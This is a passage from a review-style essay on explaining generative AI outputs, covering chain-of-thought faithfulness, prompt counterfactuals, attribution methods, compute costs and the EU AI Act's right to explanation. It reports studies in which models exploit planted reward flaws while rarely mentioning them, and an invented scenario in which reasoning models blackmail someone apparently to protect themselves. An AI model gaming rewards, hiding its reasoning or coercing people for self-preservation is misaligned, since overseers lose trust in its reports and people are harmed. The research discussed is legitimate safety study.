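Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, so in most cases the written reasoning left out something that had probably decided the answer. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

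In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in six artificial environments, each with a planted flaw that let the models earn a high reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Planted hints are artificial, and other tests give less alarming results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that says yes to both must have given a bad argument for at least one answer. They found a systematic pattern of such contradictions in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote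 out its reasoning first.

The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because a model can answer consistently and still leave out what influenced its answer. The planted hints are the more direct test of faithfulness, since the researchers knew what had changed between the two versions of the question. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The hint test still works on any model that accepts a prompt, without access to its internals.

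### What this means for the claim

The claim that explanation methods have been little explored on generative models is wrong for language models if "explanation" includes this whole range of work. It is more plausible if it covers only the methods that made image classifiers easier to explain. In the Jyväskylä review, most of the 45 individual studies used existing methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, unchanged or modified, and new methods were rare. Research labelled "explainable AI" thus stays close to the classifier methods, while research on "interpretability" has mostly taken other approaches. Someone who follows only the explainable AI literature could easily conclude that generative models have received little attention.

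The methods researchers study also differ from the ones people use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 70.6 per cent had used feature attribution, although it was the subject of only 18 per cent of the conference papers. Calderon and Reichart similarly found that people outside language processing rarely used explanations of a model's internal components and often chose SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs may therefore have done little so far for people who want an explanation of a particular answer.

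The claim has the most support for image-editing models, which are half of Dehghani's subject. The diffusion review's tables list only two of the 81 studies under models that turn one image into another. The true number is uncertain because the review counted some work on editing under image generation and left out black-box methods. Still, these counts don't suggest a large literature on why an editing model changed a picture the way it did.

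## Why one score is hard to choose for generated content

A classifier has a "dog" score ready for anyone who asks why it saw a dog. Someone who asks why a generated story is so gloomy has no such number to start from. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, met this problem when they adapted counterfactual explanations to language models. They list four challenges:

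- Existing methods expect a single, usually discrete output, such as a decision. A generated text is neither single nor discrete.
- Most of these methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, but word order matters in a prompt.
- The explanation depends on which pieces of the prompt one removes and what one puts in their place.
- The same prompt can give different outputs.

Generation also takes many steps, and each step depends on the earlier ones. Some of these difficulties are much less specific to generative models than others.

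### The size of the output

*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) compares outputs by how much information they contain. A yes-or-no classifier outputs one bit, and a classifier with a million classes outputs only about 20. A generated text or picture contains thousands to millions of bits. (An uncompressed 512-by-512-pixel colour picture takes up about 6.3 million bits.) Schneider regards a label as the result of one decision, and generated content as the result of a decision about every aspect of it.

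Users can ask why a generated text is cheerful, or why it mentions one fact and not another. Schneider considers it nearly impossible for a user to understand the reasons for every detail. Either the user has to choose a property to explain, or software has to pick one, such as the most surprising one.

A generated picture is hard to reduce to one score because two people looking at it may want to know about different things. The size of the output alone is not the obstacle, since a detector also outputs thousands of numbers. D-RISE reduced those to one by comparing them with a chosen box and label, which describe a detection completely.

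A classifier can often score generated content once someone has chosen which property to measure. Goethals and colleagues pass each generated text to a second model, which rates it for a property such as negative sentiment. They treat the two models as one system that takes a prompt and returns a score.

The explanation then depends on both models. Suppose a user wants to know which words in a prompt put snow in a picture, but the snow classifier mistakes white sand for snow. Removing "beach" would lower the score, and the explanation would wrongly link beaches to snow. Goethals and colleagues assume that a good enough classifier exists and acknowledge that whether one does depends on the property.

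Some properties are hard even for people to define. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models. One described asking for stories about a boy and his pet and getting many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. She wasn't sure whether that made the stories similar. Anyone who wanted to explain the lack of variety would have to decide this before computing a score.

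### Different outputs from the same prompt

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that alters the output. Goethals and colleagues point out that running the same prompt again might also alter a generative model's output.

They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model. The stories were often negative, but not always. When they removed the word "horrible", the average sentiment became positive, although many stories were still negative. Removing the word therefore changes the sentiment from negative to positive only on average, not necessarily for each story.

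Goethals and colleagues compute the target score from many runs of the same prompt. An average suits a user who wants stories to be cheerful in general. But if a prompt leads to toxic text in 3 or 4 per cent of runs, reducing that share to almost zero matters more than the average. They used 10 outputs per prompt in most of their tests and 100 for toxicity, because toxic outputs were rare.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Take an invented prompt, "a snowy village street at night", that produces snow in 90 per cent of pictures. Without "snowy", the share falls to 20 per cent. If *p* and *q* are the two shares and each prompt runs with *n* different seeds, the standard error of the difference is

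√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]

With 10 seeds per prompt, this is √(0.009 + 0.016), or about 0.16. The difference of 0.7 is more than four times as large, so 10 seeds are enough to show that "snowy" matters.

Now suppose removing "village" lowers the share from 0.9 to 0.8. With 10 seeds, the standard error is again 0.16, larger than the difference of 0.1. About 100 seeds per prompt would reduce the standard error to 0.05, making the difference two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Even then, about half of such experiments would miss the threshold by chance.

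Running both prompts with the same seeds can reduce the number of seeds needed. In the best case, removing "village" never adds snow to a picture that had none, so 10 per cent of the pictures lose their snow and the rest stay the same. About 36 seeds would then be enough. The reduction will usually be smaller, because changing a prompt can alter the whole picture.

Comparing single runs can easily mislead. Suppose a longer prompt also gives snow 90 per cent of the time and contains nine words that have no effect on the snow. If someone removes these words one at a time and generates one picture for each removal with a new seed, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one picture will have no snow, which would make the removed word look important.

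The researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed knew one output could mislead them, and they often looked at five to ten. That is about enough to notice the effect of "snowy", but far too few to notice the effect of "village". Less careful users may stop at one. In an earlier study that Reif and colleagues cite, people abandoned a promising prompt after one failure, or stopped testing after one success.

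### Many steps, each feeding the next

A language model generates each token using the ones it generated before, so those earlier tokens are both output and input. This makes it unclear which tokens an explanation should cover.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The word "noir" has two correct explanations, which answer different questions. The words "Le chien est" help to predict it because they make an adjective likely, but someone who asks which English word it comes from expects the answer "black".

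Nguyen measured how much this matters by applying integrated gradients to a small language model's answers to 120 factual questions. On average, 29 per cent of the attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25 per cent to the question, 10 per cent to the general instructions before it and 36 per cent to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the earlier tokens fixed and attributed only to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt's tokens changed considerably (rank correlation 0.63). The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the model's own tokens might account for a different share in longer texts.

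A user who overlooks this could try to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a model adds a false statement to a summary, and the heatmap mostly highlights the words the model wrote just before that statement. The user may conclude that the source document did not contribute to the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. A heatmap restricted to the document might reveal a passage that caused the error.

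The steps also make it harder to test what a piece of text contributes, because the model can write it again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in *Thought Branches*, using an invented scenario where the models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. They removed each sentence of the written reasoning in turn and had the model write 100 new continuations from that point. The removed idea often came back later.

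When they did not account for the idea coming back, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When they counted only the continuations in which it never came back, sentences that formed a plan had more influence on the decision, and statements about self-preservation had almost none. Masking one of two image patches that carry the same evidence causes a similar error, but in the text case the model generates the second copy itself.

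An influence can also build up gradually over many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. A heatmap for the final answer could therefore attribute it mostly to the reasoning and only slightly to the hint that shaped that reasoning.

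The steps in a diffusion model are rounds of denoising, each starting from the result of the one before. Lakhani and colleagues put the number of rounds at tens to many hundreds. A user might want to know which round determined a feature of the picture. Nguyen describes a way to answer this kind of question for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several rounds. The method disturbs a single round and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes.

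Black-box methods only compare the prompt with the finished output, so they can skip the intermediate generation steps. Gradient methods can't skip them as easily, because choosing a token is a discrete step that an ordinary gradient does not pass through. The gradient of the last token's score therefore misses any effect that a prompt word had by changing which tokens came earlier.

### Prompts as ordered words

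Removing a word from a prompt can change its grammar as well as its content. Removing "no" from "a street with no cars" reverses its meaning, while removing "with" leaves "a street no cars", which most people would still understand but nobody would normally write. If the picture then changes, the cause could be the missing meaning or the odd phrasing.

Goethals and colleagues usually replace a word with underscores, which mark where something was removed. This keeps the other words in place, but a model might respond to the gap itself, for example by filling it in. Replacing the word with a synonym gives a more natural prompt but tests only the effect of the wording.

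How the prompt is divided into pieces also matters. If someone removes only "hot" from "a hot dog on a plate", the model may draw an animal. Treating "hot dog" as one unit avoids this, and in a long prompt, whole sentences may be more useful units than words. Goethals and colleagues took the idea of flexible units from counterfactual explanations of images, which can divide a picture into regions in different ways.

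Classifiers also present this difficulty. LIME already removed words from texts given to classifiers, and masking part of a photograph also creates an unnatural input. The problem may differ in size for generative models, because a prompt can be an instruction, and removing a word may change the task itself. A vision-language model or an image editor has two inputs, so an explanation method needs one replacement for missing words and another for missing parts of the picture. The choice of replacements affects how important the words appear compared with the picture.

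Unnatural text can also hide a real influence. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Hand-written sentences had small and unstable effects on the decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

### Scores that need no sampling

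People can still use classifier methods on a language model, because choosing the next token means choosing among classes. Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to explain single words of captions, and Sundararajan and colleagues explained single words of translations. This approach works particularly well when one token contains the whole answer, such as "yes" or "no".

For longer answers, the user has to decide which token to explain and how to score it. Nguyen compared a token's raw score before the softmax, its probability and the logarithm of its probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens correlated with one another at only 0.47 to 0.62. Probability and its logarithm always rank possible next tokens in the same order, but integrated gradients uses their gradients, which differ. Classifiers have the same problem, which is partly why Simonyan and colleagues chose the score before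 the softmax.

Nguyen also found that integrated gradients failed its completeness check on this language model, a mixture of experts that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The model can switch sub-networks suddenly between the baseline and the real input, and the gradients don't reflect the jump. With 50 steps, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in score was 121 per cent of that change. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the gap to 37 per cent, and to 17 per cent with 200 steps. But the failure comes from the model's architecture, not from generating text, and the attributions still did better than random rankings on 91 per cent of tokens in a deletion test.

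A whole response can also have a single score. The user stores one response and adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

*F* = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

*y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The language model computes these probabilities deterministically, and randomness enters only when software draws a token from them. If a response of three tokens has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, *F* is the log of their product, log 0.36, or about −1.02. If masking a word of the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, *F* falls to −2.63, so the word contributed 1.61 to *F*.

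*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this score to measure how much each input token contributed to a response. *DeltaTrace* (2026) applies it to reasoning models, whose responses can include written reasoning as well as the answer. It masks part of the prompt and gives each masked token a share of the resulting change in *F*. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, and tests its method on eight models.

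But the score concerns only one particular wording. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) makes this explicit by defining token attribution as the influence of the input on a particular generated sequence. The user may care more about what the text says, as in this invented case:

| Response | Probability with the full prompt | Probability with one word masked |
|---|---|---|
| "Snow fell." | 0.6 | 0.3 |
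| "It snowed." | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Anything without snow | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the stored response is "Snow fell.", masking the input word halves the response's probability, so the word looks important. But the model has a 0.9 chance of mentioning snow with or without the word, so the word affects only how the model phrases it.

For diffusion models, a fixed seed makes a run repeatable. Lakhani and colleagues give a typical formula for one denoising step, which in simplified notation is

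*x*ₜ₋₁ = (*x*ₜ − *c*ₜ × εₜ) / √αₜ + σₜ × ηₜ

*x*ₜ is the noisy picture before the step, and εₜ is the network's estimate of the noise in it. The values *c*ₜ, αₜ and σₜ are set in advance, and ηₜ is fresh random noise. The randomness comes from the starting noise and from ηₜ at each step, and the seed fixes both.

A user can therefore remove "snowy" from the prompt, keep the seed and see how this picture changes. Fixing the seed doesn't provide a target score, so a person or a classifier still has to judge whether the picture contains snow. The comparison also covers only one seed, and the snow might remain with another.

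### Whether single outputs are the wrong thing to explain

The Jyväskylä review, *Explainable Generative AI*, concludes that explainability for generative models "cannot be defined as the justification of a single output". It argues that an explanation should show how probabilities, internal representations and random sampling together produce a range of plausible outputs.

This is partly right, because comparing two single runs can't show whether "village" makes snow more likely. Macar and colleagues similarly argue that one sample of a model's reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its decision. But they generate more samples in order to explain one particular piece of reasoning, by finding out what each sentence contributed to it.

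The snow example works in the same way. Of 100 seeds, 90 give snow with the word "snowy" and 20 give snow without it. At most 20 of the 90 snowy pictures would still have snow without the word, so at least 70 would not. The chance that a randomly chosen snowy picture would have had no snow without the word is therefore at least 70 in 90, or about 78 per cent. Running the same seed again without "snowy" shows whether that particular picture would still have snow.

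People also have good reasons to ask about a single output. If a generated summary falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person wants to know where that sentence came from, not what the model usually writes. Goethals and colleagues point to Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. The Jyväskylä review's stronger claim therefore goes too far, and the review itself lists explaining why a model generated a particular token or image region as a legitimate aim.

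The claim is more convincing for habits that don't depend on the wording of the prompt. When Reif and colleagues asked a language model for short biographies of an invented historical figure, it named most of the characters Elara. Someone who read only one biography would have no reason to find the name odd, and probably no single word of the request accounts for it. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of explanation is poorly suited to such default behaviour, because there may be no change to the prompt that makes a difference. They add that finding no such change is still informative, since it suggests that the cause is in the model rather than the prompt.

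## Access, cost and demand

Someone who has chosen a target score for generated content may still be unable to compute an explanation, because the model is closed or the method needs too many runs. If they do get an explanation, they may have nothing to check it against. Closed access hinders explanations of classifiers just as much, but explanations of generative models take more computation and are harder to check.

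### Closed models

Schneider lists lack of access among the main obstacles to explaining generative models. Commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Google are among the most widely used, but outsiders cannot see their internals or training data. Outsiders therefore cannot use any white-box method on these models or trace an output to particular training examples.

Which explanation methods remain possible depends on the interface, and interfaces differ between providers and change often. Some return only the finished text or image. Others also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, accept a seed, or show a summary of the model's written reasoning.

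| What the user has | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Finished outputs only | Mask or reword the prompt, run it many times and score the outputs with a classifier |
| A fixed seed | Compare the same run with and without a word |
| Probabilities of the top few tokens | Explain a single token, as long as it stays among the top few |
| The weights | Score any stored response, and use gradients, activations and attention |
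| The weights and the training data | Also estimate which training examples influenced an output |

To score a stored response, the user needs the probability of each of its tokens after masking part of the prompt. An interface that reports probabilities for only the most likely tokens may leave some of these out. For example, if it reports the top five and masking moves "noir" from first place to sixth, the user knows that the probability of "noir" is now no higher than that of the fifth token, but not how far it fell.

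Without a fixed seed, the user needs more runs to detect a small effect, such as the effect of the word "village" on snow. The provider may also update the model between two runs, so that the word is no longer the only difference between them.

A summary of the reasoning may leave out the sentence that mattered. With only a summary, the user also can't cut the reasoning off at a chosen point and have the model continue from there, as Macar and colleagues did.

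Providers have reasons to reveal little. Schneider gives the example of Alpaca, a language model trained on text from one of OpenAI's models, which saved its developers the cost of collecting data from people. Written reasoning would be even more valuable to a competitor training a model this way. Explanations can also help an opponent. In a study of price negotiations that Schneider describes, people asked a language model for its decision criteria and used the answer to get a better deal.

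Researchers can study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so closed access doesn't explain a shortage of research. Goethals and colleagues counted 300,930 text-generation models on the public site Hugging Face in December 2025, about 13 per cent of the site's models. Many are probably variants of the same few models, but the total includes large models such as DeepSeek R1. For image generation, researchers can download Stable Diffusion.

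Closed access matters more to a user or an auditor with a question about one particular answer, since explaining an open model doesn't show why a closed one gave that answer. A hospital that buys a closed image classifier has the same problem, because it can't run Grad-CAM on it. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) also includes explainability among the problems that generative AI shares with other machine learning. But researchers developed heatmaps on classifiers that were mostly public, while many of the generative models people use every day are closed.

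### The number of passes

*Explainable Generative AI* reports that companies rarely use these explanation methods in production and lists the computation they require as a further obstacle. How serious that obstacle is depends on what the method masks.

A detector processes a picture in one pass, so an explanation with 5,000 masks takes 5,000 passes. An image editor with 50 denoising steps often runs two passes per step, one with the instruction and one without, and uses the difference to strengthen the instruction's effect. With two passes per step, each edited picture takes 100 passes, so masking the input picture 5,000 times takes 500,000 passes for one seed and 5 million for ten.

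But a user may only want to know which words of the instruction mattered. An instruction of ten words has 2^10 = 1,024 subsets, including the complete instruction and the empty one. Running all of them gives exact Shapley values, which is hopeless for 50 image regions. Removing one word at a time takes only 11 versions, counting the original. The times below assume 20 milliseconds per pass:

| Explanation | Inputs | Passes per output | Seeds | Total passes | Time |
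|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, masked picture | 5,000 | 1 | – | 5,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| Editor, masked picture | 5,000 | 100 | 1 | 500,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Editor, masked picture | 5,000 | 100 | 10 | 5,000,000 | 28 hours |
| Editor, all subsets of ten words | 1,024 | 100 | 10 | 1,024,000 | 5.7 hours |
| Editor, one word removed at a time | 11 | 100 | 10 | 11,000 | Under 4 minutes |

The least compute-intensive option for the editor takes only about twice as many passes as the detector's heatmap, although a pass through a large editor usually takes longer than one through a detector. It can also underrate words with the same meaning, as can any method that removes one unit at a time.

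Explaining a closed editor's output requires paying for each picture generated. At a hypothetical price of 4 cents per picture, removing one word at a time with ten seeds costs $4.40, running every subset of the words costs about $410, and masking the input picture costs $2,000.

Some newer diffusion models need only a few steps. With four steps and one pass per step, 5,000 masked pictures would take 20,000 passes instead of 500,000 for one seed. Long prompts are harder because 20 words already have more than a million subsets. The user has to sample from these subsets, as LIME does with superpixels, or mask whole sentences.

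For a language model, the amount of computation depends mainly on the target score. The model can score a stored 200-token response in one pass because all the tokens are already known. Generating ten new responses of that length takes 2,000 steps for each masked prompt, although each step processes only one new token.

Computing gradients takes far fewer passes but more memory. The backward pass uses the activations from the forward pass, so the software has to keep them in memory. If one pass produces 5 gigabytes of activations, a classifier needs 5 gigabytes and an image editor that runs 100 passes needs 500, which is more than a single graphics processor holds.

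A standard technique called checkpointing avoids this. The software stores only the noisy picture after each step and recomputes the activations one step at a time during the backward pass. In this example, the activations take up about 10 gigabytes at any one time. A backward pass requires roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so recomputing raises the total by about a third, to the equivalent of 400 forward passes. That is still less than a thousandth of the 500,000 passes for a masked picture with one seed.

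The extra computation from denoising steps and seeds is specific to generative models, but it makes explanations impractical mainly when someone masks many parts of an image. Computing demands alone probably would not have kept researchers away either, since LIME became popular even though it was slow.

### Checking an explanation of generated content

Schneider argues that explanations are hard to evaluate when the outputs themselves are. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but two good summaries of the same article may have almost no sentences in common.

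The review *Explainable Generative AI* lists 13 of its 45 individual studies as having no evaluation and 14 as relying at least partly on informal evidence, such as looking at examples. It also cites 14 for measures of model performance, such as accuracy or how often the model invents facts. The groups overlap, and two of the studies listed as having no evaluation also appear under other headings. Performance measures don't test an explanation, because a model can give a correct answer while the explanation highlights the wrong words. The review found few studies that tested explanations with users, and no standard set of measures.

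Image classification and object detection have large collections of labelled pictures and boxes. These are useful but don't supply correct explanations, since a detector may rely on something outside the box, so classifiers have less of an advantage over generative models than it seems. Classifiers do have a score that everyone can measure in the same way before and after removing pixels, which makes deletion and insertion tests easy to run.

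Researchers can use an object detector to check heatmaps for parts of a generated picture. If the prompt is "a dog on a red sofa", the detector can draw a box around the generated dog, and researchers can check whether the heatmap for the word "dog" falls inside it. This tests only location, and it wouldn't work for "in a gloomy style", which affects the whole picture.

A stricter test is to plant a known cause and check whether the explanation finds it. Researchers could train an image generator to produce a blue hat whenever the prompt contains a certain meaningless word, then check whether an explanation of the hat picks out that word. If a model is writing an essay based on several documents, they could put an invented fact in only one. If the essay repeats the fact, a good explanation should point to that document.

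Neither test helps much with an essay's tone or the quality of its argument, which may depend on the whole prompt and on training. Researchers could remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the tone or quality changes, but they would first have to agree on how to measure these properties. This difficulty is more specific to generative models than closed access is.

### What users want to know

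People affected by a classifier's decision often can't change it themselves. Goethals and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved a loan $16,000 smaller. Someone who dislikes a generated picture can change the prompt and try again, which is often quicker than computing an explanation.

According to Schneider, users of generative models want to adjust outputs, verify them and trace where they came from. Each aim calls for a different explanation:

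- To adjust an output, users need to know which part of the prompt to change. Goethals and colleagues suggest using their counterfactual explanations for this, and also for red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for prompts that make a model misbehave.
- To verify a claim in a generated summary, they need the passage in the source document that supports it. A heatmap of the words that made the claim likely doesn't show whether it is true.
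- To trace an output, for example in a copyright dispute, they may need to know which training data influenced it and who supplied that data.

In *Explainable Generative AI*, Schneider says that developers want to know about a model's internals and known failures, regulators want records they can audit, and end users want help interpreting or improving an output. A medical classifier also has developers, regulators and doctors with different needs, but Schneider points out that earlier systems usually served one group and one task, while schoolchildren and companies may all use the same chatbot.

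These differences probably reduced demand for heatmaps more than demand for explanations in general. Even for older kinds of model, elaborate methods sometimes brought only modest practical benefits. Schneider cites a comparison of how explanations affected people's work with AI. The best method, counterfactuals, scored only 20 per cent better than the worst, which just showed the model's probabilities.

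### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The law could create demand as well. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives a person a right to an explanation under these conditions:

- A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, has made a decision about the person on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is high-risk and appears in Annex III of the Act. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* lists the areas in this annex, which include education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Article 86 excludes one of them, critical infrastructure.
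- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A legal opinion published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, interprets this condition to mean that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, takes precedence.

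The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and doesn't postpone Article 86. But it does postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. According to a working document from the Council of the European Union on the earlier proposal, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The final law postpones the same rules, so Article 86 has probably been in force since August 2026 without yet covering any system.

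Many systems may remain exempt from the European Union's requirements even after December 2027. Operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt unless the design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Whether Article 86 applies depends on how an organisation uses a system, not on whether the model is generative. It would not cover someone who asks a chatbot for a story, but it could cover a job applicant rejected because a language model rated the application poorly. The amended Act includes generative AI among its codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, so lawmakers evidently expected some generative systems to be high-risk. In the job applicant's case, however, the language model is used as a classifier, and its rating can serve as the target score for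 an explanation.

For generated content itself, the Act mainly requires labels. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that Article 50 now requires certain systems to disclose to users that they are dealing with AI and to mark generated content, for example with a watermark. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. A watermark identifies a picture as generated but does not explain why the model produced that picture.

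It is also uncertain whether Article 86 requires any of the technical methods described so far. Goethals and colleagues presume that explaining the system's role includes explaining why it produced an undesirable output for the affected person. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations that let people recognise a violation of their rights and react to it. BEUC asks for information such as the system's purpose and the personal data used, both of which a deployer could provide without an attribution method.

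If courts do require more, deployers of closed models will have trouble complying, because the duty falls on them and not on the company that built the model. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* criticises Article 86 for neglecting this division of responsibility. An employer that can use a language model only through an interface could still mask parts of a job application and see whether the rating changes, but would depend on the provider for information about the model's internals or training data.

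## Adapted methods for language and vision-language models

Masking methods carry over to language models with few changes once someone has chosen a target score. They mask words or sentences of the prompt instead of image patches, and a linear model fitted to the results can provide the attributions, as in LIME. The adapted methods differ mainly in what they measure after removing part of the prompt: how far the new output is from the old one, how probable the old output still is, or whether new outputs still have a certain property.

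### gSMILE

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, use the distance between outputs. Their method, which Dehghani's thesis also describes, works as follows:

1. Make variants of the prompt by leaving out or replacing some of its words.
2. Run the model on each variant *j* and measure the distance Δⱼ between its output and the output for the full prompt. This distance is the target score.
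3. Measure the distance δⱼ between the variant and the full prompt, and give the variant the weight exp(−(δⱼ / σ)²), so that variants close to the original count most.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts Δⱼ from which words are present. The size of each word's coefficient is its attribution.

Both distances are Word Mover's Distances, a version of the Wasserstein distance for texts. Each word is a point in a space where words with similar meanings are close together, and the distance between two texts is the least movement needed to turn one into the other. If "snow" and "rain" are 0.6 apart, "Snow fell" and "Rain fell" are 0.3 apart, because only half of the words have to move.

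Suppose removing "snowy" changes the output by a distance of 0.5, removing "village" changes it by 0.2, and removing both changes it by 0.7. The formula fits these results exactly and gives "snowy" 0.5 and "village" 0.2. But the distance measures only how much the output changes, not in what way, so if removing "friendly" changes the tone as much as removing "snowy" changes the content, both words get the same attribution. gSMILE can therefore show which words mattered to the output as a whole, but not which word made it gloomy.

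Before the fit, gSMILE discards prompt variants whose output did not differ significantly from the original output. This is strange, because an output that hardly changed is the best evidence that the missing words don't matter. The significance test pools the numerical representations of the two outputs and reshuffles them 100,000 times. It doesn't compare repeated runs of the same prompt, so it can't separate the effect of a missing word from ordinary variation between runs.

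The tests used three models that are now old: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

| Measure | Prompts tested | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: agreement with chosen key words (AUROC) | 10 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy: agreement with chosen key words (F1) | 10 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Stability: overlap after adding a meaningless symbol | 10 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
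| Consistency: standard deviation over ten repetitions | 1 | 0.0046 | 0.0663 | 0.0331 |
| Fidelity: weighted *R*² with 32 variants | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Fidelity: weighted *R*² with 256 variants | Probably 1 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Seconds for 60 variants | Not stated | 171 | 119 | 373 |

For the accuracy test, the researchers decided which words in each prompt were important and checked whether gSMILE ranked them highest. An AUROC of 0.84 means an important word outranked an unimportant one 84 per cent of the time. The test measures plausibility, because the researchers did not check whether the model depended on the words they chose.

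The stability scores are low. Llama and Claude scored about 0.43, which is the overlap when an explanation picks out five words before the symbol is added and five afterwards, and three are the same (3 / 7). Adding a meaningless symbol therefore changed a large part of the explanation.

*R*² is the share of the variation in Δ that the linear formula accounts for. The main fidelity test used one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", which has six words and therefore only 64 subsets. The published figures imply that the runs with 128 and 256 variants also had six words to explain. Those runs must have repeated some variants, unless they also replaced words. The formula's average error fell as the number of variants grew, but so did *R*², because the distances varied much less. The smaller error therefore doesn't show that the formula described the model better.

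Dehghani and colleagues also test faithfulness by correlating the accuracy of gSMILE's attributions on each model with that model's published score on a knowledge benchmark, and get 0.994 for AUROC. With only three models, even a correlation this high is not significant at the 5 per cent level. More importantly, the test has little to do with faithfulness as usually understood, because a model can be good at answering questions while the explanations of its answers are wrong. Removing the top-ranked words and measuring the change in the model's output would have been a more direct test.

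The comparison with LIME is also limited. gSMILE took only 5 to 9 per cent longer, probably because running the language model takes most of the time with both methods. Dehghani concludes that gSMILE is more stable than LIME, but the stability table only has results for gSMILE, on three language models. The thesis also compares distance measures for GPT-3.5, where using Wasserstein distances throughout gave an *R*² of 0.71, against 0.32 for cosine distances. However, changing the output distance also changes the target score, so the higher *R*² may only mean that the new target is easier to predict, not that it is a better one to explain.

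TokenSHAP and MExGen are also masking methods. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for the parts of a prompt, using the similarity between the response to the masked prompt and the original response as its target score. MExGen lets the user choose either a similarity measure or the probability of the original response as the target score. It starts with large units, such as sentences, and then divides the important ones further, which reduces the number of model runs on long inputs.

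### ContextCite

A user who asks a language model to summarize several articles may want to know which sentence led to a particular claim in the summary. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) calls this task context attribution and distinguishes it from finding a sentence that supports the claim. A sentence that the model misread can cause a claim that nothing in the articles supports.

ContextCite keeps the original response and measures how probable it remains when some of the source sentences are missing. If *p* is this probability, the target score is its logit:

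*F* = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

A probability is awkward to predict with a sum because it must stay between 0 and 1, whereas a logit can take any value. On the logit scale, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.9 is about as large as a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 (2.4 and 2.2).

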